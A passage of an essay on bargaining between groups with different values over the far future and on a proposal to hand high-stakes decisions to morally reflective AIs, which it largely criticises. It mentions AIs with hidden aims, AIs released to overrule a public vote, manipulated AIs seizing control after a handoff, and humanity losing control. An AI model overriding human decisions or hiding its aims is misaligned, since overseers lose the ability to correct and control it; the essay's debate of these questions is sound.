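|---|---|---|
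| Coin toss for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half each | at least 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 1% to Ruth's community, 99% to its rivals | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With the last division, each side does almost as well as if it had won the toss. Neither has to persuade the other or decide whose values are better.

Groups can also gain by trading when neither is so easily satisfied. One may prefer nearby stars while the other doesn't care about distance, or one may want resources sooner than the other. Sometimes the same resources can serve both. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Forethought expects superintelligent AI systems to find many such bargains and to make contracts that nobody can break.

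But few people might be satisfied with 1%. Forethought notes that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but give away only about $50 billion. Selfish wants can also grow without limit. Someone might want ever more years of bliss, more shrines to themselves, or more galaxies than a rival has.

The timing of the bargain also matters. While people are still fairly poor, a small share may give them most of what they want, because they are bargaining for things they will soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they may value each additional galaxy as much as the last, so a small share would no longer satisfy them. This is a reason to settle the division early, but waiting has option value because everyone would know more about what they want.

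### When sharing gains little or nothing

If both sides want everything, and value each extra galaxy as much as the last, a division that gives one side s gives the other 1 − s, so they can't both get more than 0.5. Similar values can make a good bargain harder to reach. If Annie and Bob both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, either could strike a better bargain with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

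Forethought therefore thinks that people with unlimited values will gain little from trade, and that what they achieve will depend mainly on how much they control before they trade. It roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand has unlimited altruistic values, such people will make up about one in a hundred of everyone with unlimited values.

Sharing can also fail because one side finds the other's plans abhorrent. Suppose the rivals would fill their galaxies with chicken farms. Let a be how bad a universe full of farms would be for Ruth's community, on the scale where the community's best outcome is worth 1. The 1–99 division is worth 0.95 − 0.99a to her community, and the coin toss is worth 0.5 − 0.5a. The toss is better if a is above about 0.92.

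A more equal division could still help both sides, but the gain shrinks as a rises. If a is 2, Ruth's community should prefer the toss to any division that gives the rivals more than 72.5% of the universe. If a is 10, the limit is 54.5%. If Ruth's community would regard any future with a chicken farm as worthless, every division scores 0 and only the toss gives it a chance of a future it values. It might do better to give up some of its planets in return for the rivals' promise to keep no hens. Forethought makes a similar suggestion about digital minds: a minority concerned about their treatment could improve it by conceding little to a majority that cared little either way.

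Both sides of an ordinary trade can be glad that they met, but threats can leave one side worse off. Suppose the rivals have no use for chicken farms, but say they will build them unless Ruth's community hands over its planets. Whether the community gives up the planets or refuses, it will probably wish the rivals had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats themselves, and could lose most of what they have to threats that are never carried out.

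Even a few carried-out threats can destroy much of the value of an otherwise good future. Suppose 95% of resources go to things worth having and 5% to carrying out threats, and that each unit of resources can do ten times as much harm as good. The total value is then 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. Forethought adds that on some moral views goods and bads each have a limit, so a very rich future might reach both limits and be worth nothing overall. It is unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

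These uncertainties leave Forethought only moderately hopeful. MacAskill previously put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After analysing the arguments about convergence and compromise, he now puts it at 5–10%.

The envoy could exploit the case for compromise too. He could tell Ruth that his army will burn her country unless she accepts a hundredth of it, and that a hundredth is enough for most of what she wants. The offer is better for her than the fire, but only because he is threatening her. If Ruth should accept any division that beats what her opponent threatens, the argument for sharing would favour whoever could threaten most. She needs to compare his offer with what each side had a right to beforehand, and she can't work that out from the arithmetic.

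### Deals that need a judge

Two sides that are unsure which moral view is right can both gain from a trade that depends on the answer. Suppose Ruth's community and its rivals own a planet each, and both think it equally likely that hens matter a great deal or hardly at all. Each planet Ruth's community controls is worth 10 to it if hens matter and 1 if they don't, and the reverse is true for the rivals. If each side keeps its own planet, each can expect 5.5. If they agree that Ruth's community gets both planets if hens matter and the rivals get both if they don't, each can expect 10.

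*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* describes agreements of this kind and suggests that advanced AI could serve as an arbiter both parties trust. The parties would then have to let the arbiter settle a moral question they could not settle themselves.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. If there are objective moral truths, he wants the AIs to pursue what is objectively best. Otherwise, he wants them to act like a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would become total utilitarians, that view would get half the seats.

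He guesses that a world run on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steers would have less than a tenth of that again. He does not want to hand over to just any AI, however. People should first look for:

- strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from how they behave when they could get away with misbehaving or from studying their inner workings
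- a real interest in moral truth, including some moral views that people don't hold and a readiness to change them
- a willingness to let their values change in response to new evidence
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he thinks current AIs lack
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question
- a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the big decisions mostly in consultation with AIs.

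The second condition is especially hard to check. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. If an AI tells Ruth that hens don't matter, it may understand something she doesn't or it may be defective, and she has no known answer to check it against. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter asked why an AI aligned with human values would endorse an objective morality that differed greatly from them.

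On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed training AIs to weigh evidence in different ways and checking whether they reach the same conclusions. This would help only if the AIs made their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they learned from much the same text.

### Whether values must either lock in or drift

Many people fear that an AI that reflected well would reach conclusions they found alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that, over very long periods, values will either stay roughly the same or change. Keeping them the same would require lock-in, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced their values on every later society. If values change, the future will be alien to us whoever is in charge, so this can't be a special objection to reflective AIs. He expects unguided values to drift towards whatever spreads best.

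But values can also change because people learn, and Adelstein agrees that we should aim for this kind of change. So his dilemma gives Ruth a reason to want good reflection, by people or AIs, but he needs a separate argument that AIs should be in charge of it.

A society could also protect some values and leave the rest open. It might forbid torture and guarantee everyone the right to argue and to leave, without deciding what a good life is or how many people there should be. Adelstein anticipates this reply and says it amounts to a compromise he already accepts, in which something like current human values would govern the solar system and reflective AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. He thinks the choice between lock-in and drift remains on the questions where the most is at stake.

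This is a large concession, because if people can protect their values in one region and leave them open elsewhere, lock-in can be partial. They could also divide values by subject. Adelstein says that common-sense morality would tolerate almost any use of distant galaxies except something ghastly, such as giant torture chambers. Banning those would protect one value where the stakes are highest and still leave the AIs free to decide what to build instead.

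His stronger point is that preserving any value for millions of years would be hard in practice. But his own proposal also depends on lasting commitments, because the AIs must remain honest, interested in moral truth and unwilling to lock in their opinions. If no commitment can survive that long, reflective AIs will eventually drift too. If some can, a ban on torture might be among them. He could answer that an AI devoted to moral truth would notice its own drift and correct it, but an AI devoted to preventing torture would have the same reason to guard against losing that aim.

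The greater danger with protected values is that people will protect the wrong ones. Slave owners would have protected their right to own slaves. One remedy is to make protected values difficult but not impossible to change. Suppose a change needs the approval of three generations in a row, and each generation independently judges correctly 80% of the time. A bad change would then pass less than 1% of the time, compared with 20% if one generation could decide alone. But a good change would pass only about half the time, compared with 80%. This trade-off makes sense for a ban on torture, where a mistaken repeal would be terrible. It makes less sense for a rule about how to treat hens if Ruth suspects that the present rule is already causing serious harm.

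### If reflection leads somewhere alien

Adelstein also tells people who fear alien conclusions that the future without a handoff could be dreadful, with factory farms spread across the galaxy or vast numbers of digital minds that have no rights. And he argues that if further reflection would give you a new aim, you have a reason to pursue it now, just as you already have a reason not to drink something if you would stop on learning that it was poisoned.

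A reader posted an AI-written critique on Forethought's newsletter. It objected that learning about the poison doesn't change your wish to stay alive, whereas moral reflection may change what you ultimately want. The objection is good on the present-values view. The analogy works better on the ideal-reflection view, but it can't persuade someone who rejects that view.

Adelstein also thinks the worry applies to hardly anyone, because few people believe in moral facts without caring about them. This is hard to reconcile with his case against leaving humans in charge, where he says that people have little abstract moral motivation and would probably ignore AIs that told them wild animals' suffering was enormously important. He could reply that people care but are weak-willed, like smokers who wish they could stop. But many of those smokers would still object if someone else locked up their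 cigarettes.

Others worry that reflection would make their values tidier than they want. It might lead them to accept the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Adelstein replies that if reason requires coherence, people should welcome the pressure towards it, and if it doesn't, AIs that are good at philosophy will see no need for it. That second claim seems too confident. AIs could like tidy theories because their training favoured them, and people who select AIs for stable and consistent preferences may end up with ones that like such theories.

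### The case for keeping humans in control

AIs could instead advise while humans decide. Adelstein compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives more practical reasons for doubt. AI systems often work too fast for anyone to supervise them properly, and people trust machines even after a warning. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. A human veto may therefore offer little protection, but this is hardly a reason to give machines more authority, since the people in the Volvo experiment would have been better off trusting the car less.

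The comparison with Carlsen also raises a problem for Adelstein's safeguard. He says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible, with a legal process for humans to take back control. But if humans are too ignorant to veto a single decision, it isn't clear why they would be able to judge when to cancel the whole arrangement. In Forethought's interview, he and Moorhouse discussed the opposite policy, that people should "tie ourselves to the mast". Ulysses did this because he already knew that the song was dangerous, whereas humanity would be doing it while still unsure whether the AIs or its own later judgement deserved more trust.

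A more limited veto would let AIs act alone when speed matters and the results are easy to undo, but let people block actions that can't be undone. The need for speed that Adelstein describes comes mostly from emergencies. By his own account, distant galaxies will take a very long time to reach, so people should often have time to think about what to do with them.

Another objection is that a handoff would take political power away from nearly everyone. Adelstein answers that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that most future minds will probably be digital, so refusing them political rights would exclude far more beings than a handoff would. But voters can dismiss their representatives. And the digital majority will exist only if someone creates it, so whoever creates the most minds could win every vote. A reader on Forethought's newsletter predicted that powerful people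 would do this. Adelstein replied that AIs under such people's influence wouldn't be virtuous, and so wouldn't meet his conditions. The reader answered that someone who can rewrite AIs could make them virtuous, wait for the handoff, and then rewrite them again. This seems right, because all six conditions concern what the AIs are like before the handoff.

Even without such a plot, humans might not keep the share that a compromise gave them. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that humanity could lose control of its future even if AIs followed their operators' instructions. The resources that support one "legacy human" might instead run millions of more sympathetic virtual beings, so keeping the human might come to look irresponsible. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud saw a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will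 be destroyed by 2100.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) criticizes both Adelstein's proposal and the idea of reserving a small share for humans. It discusses a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds with enormous capacity for well-being, and 0.01% to humans. It argues that this offer shows which side utilitarians would take if forced to choose, and that they may have to choose because nobody controls the development of AI precisely enough to guarantee such a division. If the public voted to keep humans in charge, utilitarians at AI companies might be tempted to release AIs that could overrule the vote.

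The size of the share alone doesn't prove indifference to humans, since Ruth's community could be nearly content with 1%. Adelstein doesn't recommend extinction either, and the claim that utilitarians would "almost certainly" choose AIs over humans is a guess about their motives. But AI Frontiers is right that the safety of a compromise depends on the people or machines who must honour it. It proposes that the government block utilitarian influence on AI development and bring AI closer to common-sense morality. This remedy has a similar weakness, because a government with the power to exclude one moral view could use that power to lock in another.

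The risk of a broken agreement can outweigh the gain from sharing. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each century that the stronger side will take the planets it promised to Ruth's community. Her community then has about a 37% chance of still having them after 10,000 years. If nearly all the value of the future lies beyond that point, the 0.95 she was promised is worth at most about 0.35, and she would have done better to toss the coin.
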